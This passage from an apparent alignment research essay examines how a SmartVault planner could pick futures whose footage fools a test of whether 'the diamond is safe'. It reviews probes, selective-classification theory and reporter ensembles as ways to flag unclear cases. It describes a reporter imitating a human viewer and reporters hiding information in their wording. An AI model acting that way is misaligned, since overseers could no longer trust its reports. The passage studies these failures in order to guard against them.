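Nobody knows the real share, but there is some reason to expect that it is not tiny, because a plan that need not keep the stone intact has more ways to produce perfect footage. The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that the test misses good-looking unclear futures no more often than others. If people's judgements shaped the test, it probably misses them more often, because they resemble the futures that people approved. If all its misses fall among the 1,000 best-looking futures, its miss rate there is 1 in 100, and the planner chooses an unclear future more than 99.99 percent of the time.

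A narrower search reduces the danger. With 1,000 candidate plans and the same proportions, only 10 futures are unclear, and the chance that any of them passes the test is about 1 percent. But it also gives the owner worse plans, which may matter when the thieves have their own planner.

### What clean tests can establish

A designer can estimate how often a determinacy test misses by trying it on futures that people already know to be unclear. Suppose it refuses all 3,000 of them. If its true miss rate were m, the probability of this result would be (1 − m)^3000, which falls to 5 percent when m is about 0.001. The designer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is at most about 0.1 percent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives doctors a rule of thumb based on the same reasoning. If a complication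 has not occurred in n patients, its risk may still be as high as 3/n, provided that n is above 30.

With a miss rate of 0.1 percent, the test let through ten of the 10,000 unclear futures. The table shows how many would get through at lower miss rates, and how many clean test cases it would take to establish each rate.

| Miss rate | Unclear futures that pass, on average | Chance that at least one passes | Clean test cases needed |
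|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | over 99.99% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 3,000,000 |

Only unclear futures count towards the last column, since a clear future can't be falsely cleared. Using two tests could achieve the same miss rate with fewer of them. If each test misses 1 in 1,000 and their misses are independent, requiring approval from both lowers the miss rate to 1 in 1,000,000. However, two tests that learned from the same known cases may well miss the same futures, in which case the second doesn't lower the miss rate. Requiring both approvals also adds false alarms. If each test refuses 30 percent of the harmless plans and their refusals are independent, together they refuse 51 percent.

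Extrapolation is another way to reduce the amount of testing needed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict rare failures from small tests of language models. They measured the probability that each query would produce a harmful output, instead of recording whether it did. After a mathematical transformation, the highest of these probabilities grow roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fitted a line to the ten highest values in a small test and extended it. In one experiment, where the queries asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical or biological substances, they used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the riskiest single query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and was too low 34 percent of the time.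 A designer could adapt the method to a determinacy test that gives a graded score rather than a verdict. But a factor of ten is the difference between adjacent rows of the table, and the forecasts assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution.

The rule of three also assumes that the designer fixes the number of test cases in advance. Consider a designer who starts a new run of 3,000 cases after every miss and stops at the first clean run. With a test that really misses 1 in 1,000, each run has a 5 percent chance of being clean, so after 14 runs the designer is more likely than not to have seen one, without having improved the test at all. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a bound that stays valid whenever the tester decides to stop. It concerns the probability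 that the next trial will reveal a kind of failure that the tester has not seen before. The method resembles a series of bets that such new failures are rarer than some rate u. Each trial multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(u − x)

where λ is the size of the bet, and x is 1 if the trial shows a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise. If new failures are at least as common as u, the gambler cannot expect to gain, so a large fortune is evidence that they are rarer. This suits a designer who repairs the test as errors come to light, first for ground diamonds, then for rebuilt ones, and wants to know how likely a further kind is.

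Both bounds depend on people labelling the test cases correctly. If a labeller marks an unclear future as clear, and the test wrongly clears it, the error is recorded as a success. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar problem in training a reporter, where a single wrong label in a billion might be too many. They think such accuracy may be achievable with enough care, partly because labellers can decline to judge whenever an AI critic points out how they might be wrong. That remedy is a poor fit here because a determinacy test is most likely to fail on borderline cases. If labellers set aside every case that makes them hesitate, the 3,000 test cases will all be plainly unclear ones.

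Finally, the bounds hold only for futures like the test cases. Suppose the 3,000 test cases are all diamonds that someone has ground up, split or rebuilt, and the planner finds a fourth kind of unclear future that the test always judges clear. If that kind makes up 5 percent of the unclear futures in the planner's search, the test misses at least 5 percent of them, fifty times the bound. Li and colleagues extend their method to futures drawn from a different distribution than the test cases, but the tester has to know how the two distributions differ.

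The designer could remove the difference by testing on the planner's own choices. That would mean running thousands of searches without carrying out any of the plans, and labeling whether the question has a clear answer in each chosen future. The test cases would then be selected the same way as in use, until the designer repaired the test or widened the search, either of which would change what the planner chooses. But nobody can label any chosen futures that people cannot understand, which is why the designer wanted a determinacy test.

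## Asking the model to say when a question has no clear answer

The most direct way to test whether a question about a forecast has a clear answer is to let the reporter reply "no clear answer" as well as "yes" or "no". The planner then refuses every future that doesn't get a "yes". The reporter learns from examples and a way to score answers, both supplied by people, so nobody has to write down where a concept stops applying. What it learns depends on which questions people ask in training and how heavily they penalize each kind of mistake.

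### What the scoring rewards

Christiano and colleagues give their training procedure as a few lines of code. Each round starts from a recorded episode, with footage from before the system acts, its actions, and footage from afterwards. The predictor condenses the episode into a list of numbers, z. A person who has seen the episode asks a question, the reporter answers it from z, and the person scores the answer, giving 0 to a good one and a higher number to a bad one. The procedure then adjusts the reporter to lower its score. When the planner later considers a plan, no footage of the outcome exists, so the predictor draws z from its forecast.

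A comment in the code requires that the question "should be one a human thinks can be answered unambiguously". Diamond dust therefore comes up in training only if the person fails to notice it. Adding "no clear answer" as a third option changes nothing, because it is wrong in every training example and the reporter learns never to give it.

If people drop the requirement and ask about the dust anyway, the result depends on the scoring rule. Christiano and colleagues worry that a reporter that has to match people's answers exactly will score better by copying whatever is arbitrary in them. They propose a more forgiving rule, which generates an alternative to the reporter's answer and gives a penalty of 1 if the reporter's answer is unambiguously worse, and 0 otherwise. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", neither is unambiguously worse for a heap of dust, so the penalty is 0 either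 way and the example has no effect on the reporter. That is reasonable for narrow elicitation, which sets border cases aside, but it leaves the reporter's answer about the dust to chance.

Once "no clear answer" is one of the alternatives, a "yes" about the dust can be unambiguously worse than that answer and receive a loss of 1. This works only if the labellers agree that the dust is an unclear case. If some of them think the diamond is plainly gone, the forgiving rule gives no penalty. So the reporter learns only from the unclear cases that all the labellers recognise as unclear. Exact matching would use all the labels, but labels near a border depend on who is labelling, and a reporter can predict them only by modelling the labellers. This would reward the human simulator in the cases that the designer added to train the third answer.

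The designer also has to set a penalty for refusing to answer. Suppose a "yes" in an unclear future carries a penalty of 1, and a needless "no clear answer" carries a penalty of c. The trade-off is the same as in the owner's choice of plans. A reporter that minimises its average penalty answers "yes" only if the probability p that the diamond is clearly safe exceeds 1 / (1 + c). If c is 1, as under the forgiving rule, the reporter answers "yes" as soon as safety is more likely than not. If c is 0, it can refuse every time without penalty. If c is 1/999, it answers "yes" only when p exceeds 99.9 percent, but then a few careless labels can make it useless. If people mistakenly mark 2 in 1,000 intact diamonds as unclear, in no particular pattern, the reporter's best estimate of p for an ordinary intact diamond is 99.8 percent, so it minimises its penalty by refusing in every future.

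A safer design has the reporter supply probabilities and the planner apply the threshold. Christiano and colleagues note that one can estimate probabilities by drawing many samples. For a single plan, the predictor might draw 1,000 versions of z, and the reporter might answer "yes" for 520 of them, "no clear answer" for 460 and "no" for 20. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the answer a system considers most probable. By that definition, a three-answer reporter could honestly give a single "yes" here, although no careful owner would accept the plan.

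### Unclear in fact, or unclear to a viewer

To teach the third answer, people need examples of it. They can grind a cheap diamond to dust on camera, split another, and label both cases "no clear answer". At least two reporters will fit these labels: one that answers from what happened to the diamond, and one that works out from the footage whether a person watching it would find the question unclear. The table compares them in four cases, assuming that a diamond rebuilt from its atoms is an unclear case.

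| What happens | What the camera shows | Reporter that answers from events | Reporter that imitates a viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing touches the diamond | An intact diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A machine grinds the diamond on its pedestal | A heap of dust | No clear answer | No clear answer |
| Machines take the diamond apart off camera, atom by atom, and rebuild it | An intact diamond | No clear answer | Yes |
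| A faulty lens makes the untouched diamond look like powder | A heap of dust | Yes | No clear answer |

People can label the cases in which nothing touches the diamond or a machine grinds it in plain view, and the reporters agree on those. The faulty lens causes a false alarm, so the owner loses one plan. The hidden rebuild causes a false clearance, and a planner is also more likely to choose it because its footage is perfect. Adding a third answer reproduces the original problem, because a reporter can learn when a viewer would say "unclear" as easily as it can learn when a viewer would say "the diamond is there."

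Staged deceptions help only as much as they did with camera tampering. An operator could split the diamond off camera, glue the halves together, put it back on the pedestal and label the case themselves. That would rule out a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates a viewer who suspects every trick a human operator could play. That second reporter would still fail on the atom-by-atom rebuild, because no operator can stage it.

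Mistaken labels may do more damage here than they do for the plain question. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, any system that earns the highest reward under any change in its environment will simulate the evaluator. Mistakes about unclear cases are likely to be predictable. People who see a whole diamond feel no doubt, so they will label the case "yes" even when a hidden change has made the question unclear. The proof covers only questions with a definite answer, so applying it to clarity means adding a variable that is either "clear" or "unclear", although the border between the two is itself blurred.

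Christiano and colleagues suggest a way to handle a small number of bad labels. If the designer has some situations in which the honest reporter and the simulator disagree, they can trace which training examples push the reporter towards simulation, then discard those examples or relabel them more carefully. If the reporter can also answer that a question has no clear answer, many of the flagged examples would probably be border cases, where labels are least reliable. Discarding them all would leave the reporter with few examples of that third answer to learn from.

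### What experiments on language models have measured

Researchers have not tried a three-answer reporter on anything like the SmartVault, but they have run many tests of whether language models detect questions that have no answer. The results apply to the reporter only if those questions lack an answer for the same reason as the ones the reporter would have to flag. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of "harmful", which has several meanings. Even after somebody picks one, such as emotional harm, it can be unclear whether a particular case counts. Detecting ambiguous wording does not resolve that remaining doubt.

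Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, studied questions that were ambiguous because they lacked something such as a time or a place. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal values, on 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions and tested them on 1,000 of each. Across three models and two collections of questions, the probes were right 90.7 to 97.1 percent of the time, and a handful of neurons, sometimes only one, carried most of the signal. These results concern only the question itself. "Is the diamond in the vault?" has the same wording in every future, so a detector that responds only to the wording would classify it the same way in every future. Zhang and colleagues also define the signal as one that people should be able to detect, which excludes cases that people could not label.

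A question can also lack an answer because the facts are missing. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, gave two models passages paired with questions that the passages might or might not answer. At each layer and position they examined, they averaged a model's internal activations over unanswerable examples and subtracted the average over answerable ones. Each difference was a candidate direction, and they kept the one that most increased the model's tendency to output "unanswerable" when added to its activations. To classify a new question, they measured how far its activations pointed in that direction.

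When the test questions came from the same collection as the training examples, the direction caught 83.6 percent of the unanswerable questions for one model and 81.9 percent for the other. On other collections its catch rate fell by 7.4 percent on average, compared with 30.2 percent for a conventionally trained classifier. Lavi and colleagues then applied it to a collection called SelfAware, whose questions lack an answer because, for instance, they are subjective or philosophical, or scientists disagree about them. These reasons are much closer to indeterminacy than a missing fact is. The direction's F1 scores were 71 to 79 on SelfAware but only 59 to 62 on questions with false presuppositions. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that a method catches with the share of flagged questions that are truly unanswerable, and 100 is perfect.

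The transfer is the best evidence so far that a model might have a general signal for "this has no answer", which a reporter could learn from easy examples and apply elsewhere. But Lavi and colleagues got these scores by setting a new threshold for each collection, using labelled examples from it. With the old threshold, the SelfAware scores were between 46 and 57. Nobody has labelled examples from the futures that a strong planner would find, so the lower scores are the relevant ones for a determinacy test. When the researchers added the direction at full strength, the models declined to answer 96.8 percent of the unanswerable questions and 95.2 percent of the answerable ones, so it is also uncertain whether the direction represents a judgement about the question or only a disposition to decline.

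Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, come closest to the design of a three-answer reporter. They trained probes to sort statements into true, false and neither, and tested them on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their definition of the third class uses what a model has learned, K, and two thresholds, ζ and ξ. A statement φ is neither if

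P(φ given K) < ζ and P(not φ given K) < ξ

The "neither" class covers cases where the model has too little support for either the statement or its opposite. The probe consists of three linear classifiers, one for each class, and a further step that turns their scores into probabilities. It examines every word of a statement, since the signal may not be at the end. The researchers compared it with several two-way probes that distinguish only true from false. To let these probes abstain, they added a statistical procedure that lists every label the evidence leaves open, and counted a statement as neither unless the list contained exactly one label.

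The two-way probes often confidently classified statements from the third class as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe separated the classes better and generalized better to topics it had not trained on. The directions for true and false also turned out not to be simple opposites. These results count against a simple version of the three-answer reporter, in which the designer trains only on "yes" and "no" and treats low confidence as "no clear answer". Such a reporter may be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training.

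The third class measures ignorance, though. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad filled it with statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They chose simple statements whose truth does not depend on context, which rules out border cases. Their definition also could not distinguish ignorance from border cases, since a model might lack support for both "this is the same diamond" and its opposite because it doesn't know what happened, or because it knows and the concept doesn't settle the matter. Invented words may also leave their own trace in a model's activations. Success in moving between topics doesn't exclude this, because all three topics (cities, medicines and word meanings) used invented words for the third class. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call for further checks that such statements capture how models represent unknown, ambiguous or context-dependent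 facts.

Refusing out of ignorance does no harm in a one-sided test. The danger is a well-informed model that represents every atom of a rebuilt diamond, because a probe for ignorance would find no gap in its knowledge.

Only a few tests include real borderline cases. *VAQUUM* (2025) pairs images of objects with statements that use words such as "few" and "many", and compares people's judgements of the statements with those of vision-language models. The models follow the human pattern to some extent, but how closely depends on the evaluation method. *From Scalars to Tensors* (2026) uses five sentences, including "The number of stars in the universe is even" for ignorance and one about whether a man of 1.75 metres is tall for vagueness. This is the right contrast, but one sentence of each kind can't show whether a model handles vagueness in general.

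*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) has a larger set of 85 prompts built from 17 logical, philosophical and linguistic puzzles. Each puzzle appears in a standard wording and three variations, alongside a similar statement without the difficulty. Models have to choose between "coherent", "contradiction", "paradox" and "underdetermined". "Underdetermined" means a genuine conceptual question that involves no contradiction, which is closer to the rebuilt diamond than missing facts or vague quantities are. The similar statement is a useful control because it keeps much of the puzzle's vocabulary, so a model can't succeed just by reacting to philosophical words.

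In these tests, the designers either knew the right label or asked people for it. Nobody could answer some of the questions, but people could still recognise that they were unanswerable. None of the tests shows what a model does in a case that looks clear to people but isn't. *VAQUUM* scores models by their agreement with people, so an exact human simulator would get a perfect score.

A model may also fail to say that a question has no clear answer even when its internal state reflects this. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions, which included subjective questions and questions with unknown answers, missing details or false premises. Further training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24 percent worse, on average, at declining to answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such reasoning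 models distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems internally but fail to decline the unsolvable ones. This favours a separate reporter with access to the predictor's state over asking the predictor directly, but it doesn't show that the reporter would learn the right thing from that state.

### Whether clarity is easier to learn than the answer

People can supply unclear examples for thousands of ordinary concepts, from heaps to twilight, but can stage only a limited number of diamond thefts. If a predictor used the same internal signal whenever a concept didn't settle a case, a reporter could learn that signal from heaps and apply it to diamonds. The transfer that Lavi and colleagues found gives this hope a little support.

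The main reason for doubt is that a predictor has less need to represent whether a question is clear than to represent what happened to the diamond. The signs Christiano and colleagues list that a model knows a fact include that the fact has observable effects and that tracking it improves the model's predictions. A hidden theft meets both conditions because it explains why the footage looks as it does and what might go wrong later. Whether a rebuilt diamond counts as the same diamond does not affect what any camera will show, unless people start to argue about it. A predictor would therefore have reason to represent the unclarity mainly as a fact about what people would say. The reporter could easily find that representation, but it might describe the reaction of people who have only seen the footage.

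The designer needs to know how people would react if they knew what happened. A predictor with a good model of people might be able to predict this if it were given a description of the events instead of the footage. Producing that description is itself a translation task, but perhaps a smaller one than full translation. For example, "Machines took the diamond apart and put it back together" is enough to make an informed person hesitate, even without an account of where each atom went. When a rough description like this exposes the doubt, learning whether the question has a clear answer would be easier than learning the answer. It would not be easier when the doubt depends on details, such as how many atoms have been replaced in a slow exchange.

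Researchers could test this in a small simulated world with a limited camera. They would invent a concept whose definition deliberately leaves some cases undefined, so that they know where the question has no clear answer. They would train a reporter on labels from observers who see only the camera footage, plus some staged cases, and then test it on pairs of episodes with identical footage. In one episode of each pair, a hidden event makes the question unclear; in the other, the event doesn't happen. A reporter that relies on footage alone has to give the same answer to both. If the reporter flagged the question as unclear in 400 of 1,000 altered episodes and only 20 of their unaltered counterparts, it would be using something that the footage doesn't show.

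The comparison with the plain question needs a second reporter, trained in the same way but to answer only "yes" or "no", and tested on pairs that differ by a hidden theft. If the first reporter succeeded on kinds of hidden change that were absent from its training while the second kept missing thefts, clarity would be easier to learn honestly than the plain answer. The researchers would also have to include harmless hidden events that are just as rare, such as a machine carrying the object around the room and putting it back. If the first reporter flags those too, it has learned to notice unusual events. They should also ask a question about the altered episodes that still has a plain answer, such as whether any of the object's material is in the room. If the first reporter flags that question too, it is judging the scene regardless of what was asked.

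## Comparing several translations that fit the known cases

A reporter can learn to answer "no clear answer" only from unclear examples, and people can supply only the ones they recognise as unclear. Another procedure does without such examples. The designer keeps the plain question, "Is the diamond in the vault?", and collects many reporters that answer only "yes" or "no", each of which agrees with people on every known case. When the planner proposes a future, all of them answer, and the test refuses the future if they disagree. It also refuses if they all answer "no", because the owner wants a clear yes. If r1 to rn are the reporters, the test approves the set

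A = {s : r1(s) = r2(s) = … = rn(s) = yes}

The hope is that reporters which fit the known cases equally well will start to disagree where the concept stops giving clear answers. For example, a reporter that looks for enough crystalline carbon and one that looks for a single stone agree about an untouched diamond but disagree about a heap of diamond dust, even if nobody thought of dust when choosing them. Comparing reporters may work better than trusting a single reporter's confidence, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found can be high even for statements about invented things.

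### Truth on every way of making a word precise

Supervaluationism, which Kit Fine developed in "Vagueness, Truth and Logic" (1975), is a philosophical model for this procedure. On this view, a vague word can be made precise in several ways, called sharpenings. A sharpening is admissible if it respects the clear cases and the connections between cases. For example, if a diamond with 1,000 replaced atoms counts as the owner's, so must one with 999. A statement is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and neither if it is true on some and false on others.

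Supervaluationism preserves some ordinary logic. "Either this dust is the diamond or it is not" is true because every sharpening makes one half true, though not always the same half. Critics dislike a related consequence. Every sharpening has a cutoff, so it is also true that some exact number of replaced atoms turns the diamond into a different one, even though this is not true of any particular number. A designer can use this account of determinacy without accepting that consequence, as long as nobody asks the reporters whether such a number exists.

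The reporters stand in for the admissible sharpenings but may not match them exactly. If the collection includes a reporter for every admissible sharpening, and those reporters are right about what happens, then a unanimous "yes" is a clear yes. Adding other reporters can't make the test approve a future it would have refused, so a bad reporter causes false alarms at worst, while a missing one can let the test approve a future it should refuse. Nobody can list the admissible sharpenings exactly, since "admissible" is itself vague, but a cautious designer can include reporters for the doubtful ones.

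A reporter also has to work out what happened from the predictor's state before it can apply any sharpening. Two reporters may therefore disagree because they use the word "diamond" differently or because one has missed a theft, and the test rejects the question in both cases.

### Three meanings over ten futures

Suppose that the question is "Is the same diamond in the vault?" and that three reporters always get the facts right but use different meanings:

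- Material: at least 90 percent of the original atoms are in the vault, in the form of diamond.
- History: a single stone in the vault has an unbroken history that goes back to the original stone.
- Build: a single stone in the vault has the original cut and contains at least 90 percent of the original atoms.

| What happens | Material | History | Build | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approves |
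| A machine moves it to another shelf | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approves |
| A cleaner rubs off one atom in a million | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approves |
| A thief carries it away | No | No | No | Refuses |
| A thief swaps it for a glass copy | No | No | No | Refuses |
| A machine grinds it and leaves the dust | Yes | No | No | Refuses |
| Machines take it apart and rebuild it | Yes | No | Yes | Refuses |
| Machines exchange every atom, one at a time | No | Yes | No | Refuses |
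| A jeweller recuts it and takes away a third | No | Yes | No | Refuses |
| Machines rebuild the vault in another city, around the untouched diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approves |

The test catches the dust, the rebuilt diamond and the slow exchange, all of which would have been hard to label. A majority vote would have approved the rebuilt diamond two to one.

Refusing the question about the recut stone is probably a false alarm, because people still call the Koh-i-Noor by that name although Queen Victoria's jewellers cut away more than a third of it in 1852. The last row is a false clearance. The three meanings differ only over "the same diamond", so they agree even though the building may no longer be the owner's vault. Adding ten more meanings of "the same diamond" would not help, because the uncertainty is about the word "vault".

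The number of candidates is also a poor measure of their variety. Material gives a "yes" whenever Build does, so removing Material would leave every verdict in the table unchanged. A candidate adds protection only if it gives a "no" somewhere that all the others give a "yes".

### Where candidates disagree along a scale

A slow exchange of atoms shows how the known cases determine where the candidates disagree. Let x be the percentage of atoms that a plan replaces. People have labelled 0, 1 and 2 percent "yes", and 90 and 100 percent "no". Each candidate gives "yes" if x is at most its threshold t. Every threshold from 2 up to, but not including, 90 fits the labels, so the candidates can disagree whenever x is strictly between 2 and 90.

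```
x =  0    2                                     90    100
     |yes |        candidates disagree          | no  |
```

A confident "yes" at 3 percent would move the left edge of the region of disagreement to 3. If people decline to label the unclear cases, the middle stays in that region however many clear cases they add, which is what the designer wants. But if a careless labeller marks 30 percent as "yes", every candidate with a threshold below 30 drops out, and the test then approves any plan that replaces up to 30 percent of the atoms.

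How the designer finds the candidates also matters. Suppose again that the clear cases end somewhere between 2 and 5 percent. If the designer draws five thresholds at random between 2 and 90, the strictest will be about 17 on average, and the test will approve many unclear futures. The designer would need 87 random draws for a 95 percent chance that the strictest is below 5. A designer who looks for the strictest candidate needs only one, with its threshold at 2. The designer can therefore check, for each proposed future, whether any reporter that fits the known cases would answer "no", instead of sampling reporters.

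### What learning theory guarantees

Learning theorists have studied this procedure under other names, usually assuming that every case has a right answer and that some rule in a known collection always gives it. That assumption fails for a heap of dust, but some of their guarantees hold whichever rule in the collection is right. Suppose the collection contains every admissible sharpening, and a learner never errs whichever rule is right. Then each "yes" it gives is correct on every admissible sharpening, which supervaluationism counts as a clear yes.

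The guarantee that best fits a planner comes from *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008). In this framework, an adversary chooses the right rule and then every input. The learner may answer "I don't know", but any other answer must be accurate, apart from a small allowed probability that the whole run fails. When the learner abstains, it sees the true answer or a noisy version of it, and it may abstain only a limited number of times.

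With a finite collection of rules and no noise, a learner can keep every rule that has not yet been wrong and answer only when they all agree. Each abstention then eliminates at least one rule, so N rules allow at most N − 1 abstentions. Li, Littman and Walsh imagine a bar where a fight breaks out whenever a certain troublemaker is present and a certain peacemaker is absent. With ten patrons there are 90 pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner abstains at most 89 times, although 1,024 groups could turn up.

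Because the adversary may choose each input, the guarantee covers a single future picked by a planner. But it doesn't help us choose a collection that contains the right rule. It also relies on someone supplying the true answer after each abstention, which nobody can do for a future that people don't understand. Without those answers, the learner still makes no mistakes, but it may abstain forever.

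If the right rule requires every condition in some subset of n possible ones, a learner that guesses "no" when in doubt makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a learner that has to abstain instead may do so about 2^(n/2) times, or about a billion times for 60 possible conditions. The one-sided standard avoids this problem because it treats "no" and "I don't know" the same way. The owner approves a future only if it meets every condition that all the known "yes" cases met, and wrongly refuses at most n + 1 good plans, provided that people can recognise each one afterwards. Someone still has to write down conditions that matter to diamonds, because a list of the predictor's internal values would rule out nearly every new future.

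El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked how much a learner has to refuse if it may never be wrong. Their learner also rejects any case on which the rules that fit its training examples disagree. They prove that no other learner that never errs can accept more cases. For a finite collection of N rules and m training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

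share of cases accepted ≥ 1 − c · (N + ln(1/δ)) / m

where c is a constant. If we set c to 1 for illustration, 90 rules and 10,000 examples give a refusal rate below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. But a rule with 30 on-off settings has about a billion versions, so the formula promises nothing until there are more than a billion examples. For an infinite collection there may be no promise at all. Even for rules that only draw a straight boundary between "yes" and "no", El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a distribution of cases on which any learner that never errs has to reject everything.

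If the collection contains the right rule and the labels are correct, the guarantee of never being wrong holds for every case, including a future chosen by a planner. The guarantee about how many cases the learner accepts does not cover such futures, because it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training examples, and the planner is looking for unusual futures. The test could accept 99 percent of ordinary futures but none of the plans that stop the thieves.

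The right rule may also be missing from the collection. El-Yaniv and Wiener's *Agnostic Selective Classification* shows that, under a technical condition, a learner that may abstain can match the best rule in its collection, and that it abstains on a smaller region as examples accumulate. But if the best available rule gives the answer "yes" for dust, a learner that matches it may do the same. The guarantee covers average performance, so it doesn't protect the owner from a planner that searches for cases the learner gets wrong.

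*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) allows new cases to differ from old ones in any way. The learner receives labelled examples from the old source and unlabelled ones from the new source, which suits the SmartVault, where forecasts are plentiful but few are labelled. The learner either rejects the whole batch or returns a classifier that, with high probability, is wrong on at most a fraction ε of cases from the new source. If the two sources are the same, it must accept with high probability, so it can't satisfy the definition by always rejecting.

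In one version of the method, the learner narrows down the possible rules and counts the new cases on which the remaining rules disagree. In the atom example, suppose the planner produces 10,000 forecasts and 80 of them fall between 2 and 90 percent. Any rule with a threshold in that range can be wrong about at most those 80, so a designer who tolerates a 1 percent error rate could accept a threshold of 45 percent. But this error limit applies to the whole batch, while the system carries out only one plan, and the planner may choose one of the 80. The owner could refuse those 80, but that would be the unanimity test again.

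The learner must also work out which rules remain possible, which takes a great deal of computation when the rules are complicated. Klivans and colleagues prove that for some collections of rules, any such learner needs time exponential in the number of dimensions, far more than ordinary learning takes. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks, and for bounded training data its algorithms match the best known running times for ordinary learning. But the guarantee is weak if no single function fits both the old and new cases well, and people cannot measure that fit without labels for the strange futures.

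### Too many candidates

The theorems assume a small collection of rules, but reporters are usually neural networks, which can fit almost anything. If the designer allows every network that agrees with the known cases, at least one of them will output "no" for almost any new future. The test is then too conservative to be useful, because it approves little beyond what people could have approved themselves.

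El-Yaniv and Wiener give an efficient check for rules that separate "yes" cases from "no" cases with a straight boundary. The learner adds the new case to the labelled examples, once as a "yes" and once as a "no", and tests each time whether a straight boundary can still separate the two classes. If it can both times, the learner declines to answer. Suppose a predictor's state contains 1,000,000 values and people have labelled 10,000 cases. Barring coincidences, a weighted sum of the values can reproduce any pattern of answers to those cases along with either answer to a new case, so the learner declines to answer the new case.

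Many of these reporters are contrived. A reporter is in effect a dictionary that pairs human words with patterns in the predictor's state, and any dictionary that makes the teacher's answers true fits the training data. It could pair "diamond" with a mixture of the lighting and the position of a fire door that happened to match the labels, instead of with the pattern that represents diamonds. Its answers would be true under its own definitions, so it would pass a check that a reporter never misstates what it reads.

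Requiring the answers to be consistent with one another does not solve this. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, has an interpretation that makes them all true. Logicians can build one from the symbols alone, ignoring what the words originally meant. A large predictor contains plenty of material for a learning process to build something similar. Asking more questions and penalizing complexity would rule out many contrived interpretations, but might not rule out a reporter that works out what the teacher would say and then looks for an interpretation that makes it true.

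The designer needs another way to narrow the collection without excluding the direct translator. Limiting the length of reporters works poorly, because the direct translator may be very long, and a limit that allows it may also allow a vast number of other rules.

We could also favour reporters whose answers change gradually. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal of this kind by Sam Marks. In the example, a thief puts a false screen in front of the camera, and each attempt takes half as long as the one before. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the footage. A direct translator would give nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but a human simulator would suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe". However, it is hard to decide when two futures are close. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting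 the word "not" changes its state only slightly but describes a very different world. A rule that favours gradual change might then exclude the translator and keep the simulator.

### Too few candidates, or too alike

If the designer trains 20 copies of the same network on the same labels, they may well make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be little evidence that they are right. The designer has to make the reporters differ in ways that matter. Any reporter can veto a future, so one direct translator is enough to stop a theft that 19 human simulators miss, even if the designer doesn't know which reporter is the translator. Catching the dust is harder, because a translator may use a definition of "the diamond" that includes the dust.

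A designer can vary the reporters by giving each one a random subset of the predictor's internal values, in the hope that some subsets contain enough to translate but too little to imitate a viewer. The Alignment Research Center objects that a reporter may need far fewer values to imitate a viewer than to translate, in which case almost every subset that allows translation would also allow imitation. As an invented example, suppose each value has an even chance of being in the subset and a translator needs ten particular values. Only 1 subset in 1,024 contains them all. If a reporter can imitate a viewer using any one of 20 separate groups of three other values, about 93 percent of the subsets that allow translation also contain at least one of those groups. The designer would have to train about 15,000 reporters, on average, to get one that could translate but not imitate.

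Another way is to reward reporters for giving varied answers. The Alignment Research Center points out that a reporter can vary its answers without looking at what happened. It can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a viewer of the footage would consider possible. Several such reporters disagree when the footage leaves a viewer in doubt. But if machines rebuilt the diamond off camera, the reporters all say it is there, because a viewer would have no doubt.

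The center thought it more promising to reward a reporter when its answers help another AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal values. Random answers are of little use to an AI with limited computing power. But the reporter could hide information in its wording, or in answers that people cannot check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Some proposals limited this, for instance by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. These won prizes, although the center still described a possible way around them.

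### A human simulator in the collection

If the collection includes a human simulator, a hidden theft can look like an unclear case. Suppose a thief leaves a perfect fake on the pedestal, and the question is whether the original is still there. A direct translator outputs "no" and the simulator outputs "yes", so the reporters' answers differ even though the question has a clear answer. The procedure therefore fails as a full test of determinacy, but refusing to answer is still the right decision under the one-sided standard.

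The planner searches for plans with good footage, and a simulator's answer is "yes" for nearly all of those. Its false alarms over bad footage should therefore do the owner little harm, but it also rarely catches a bad plan that the planner proposes. If every reporter in the collection is a simulator, the unanimity test approves the same futures an ordinary viewer would.

### When translations have to agree

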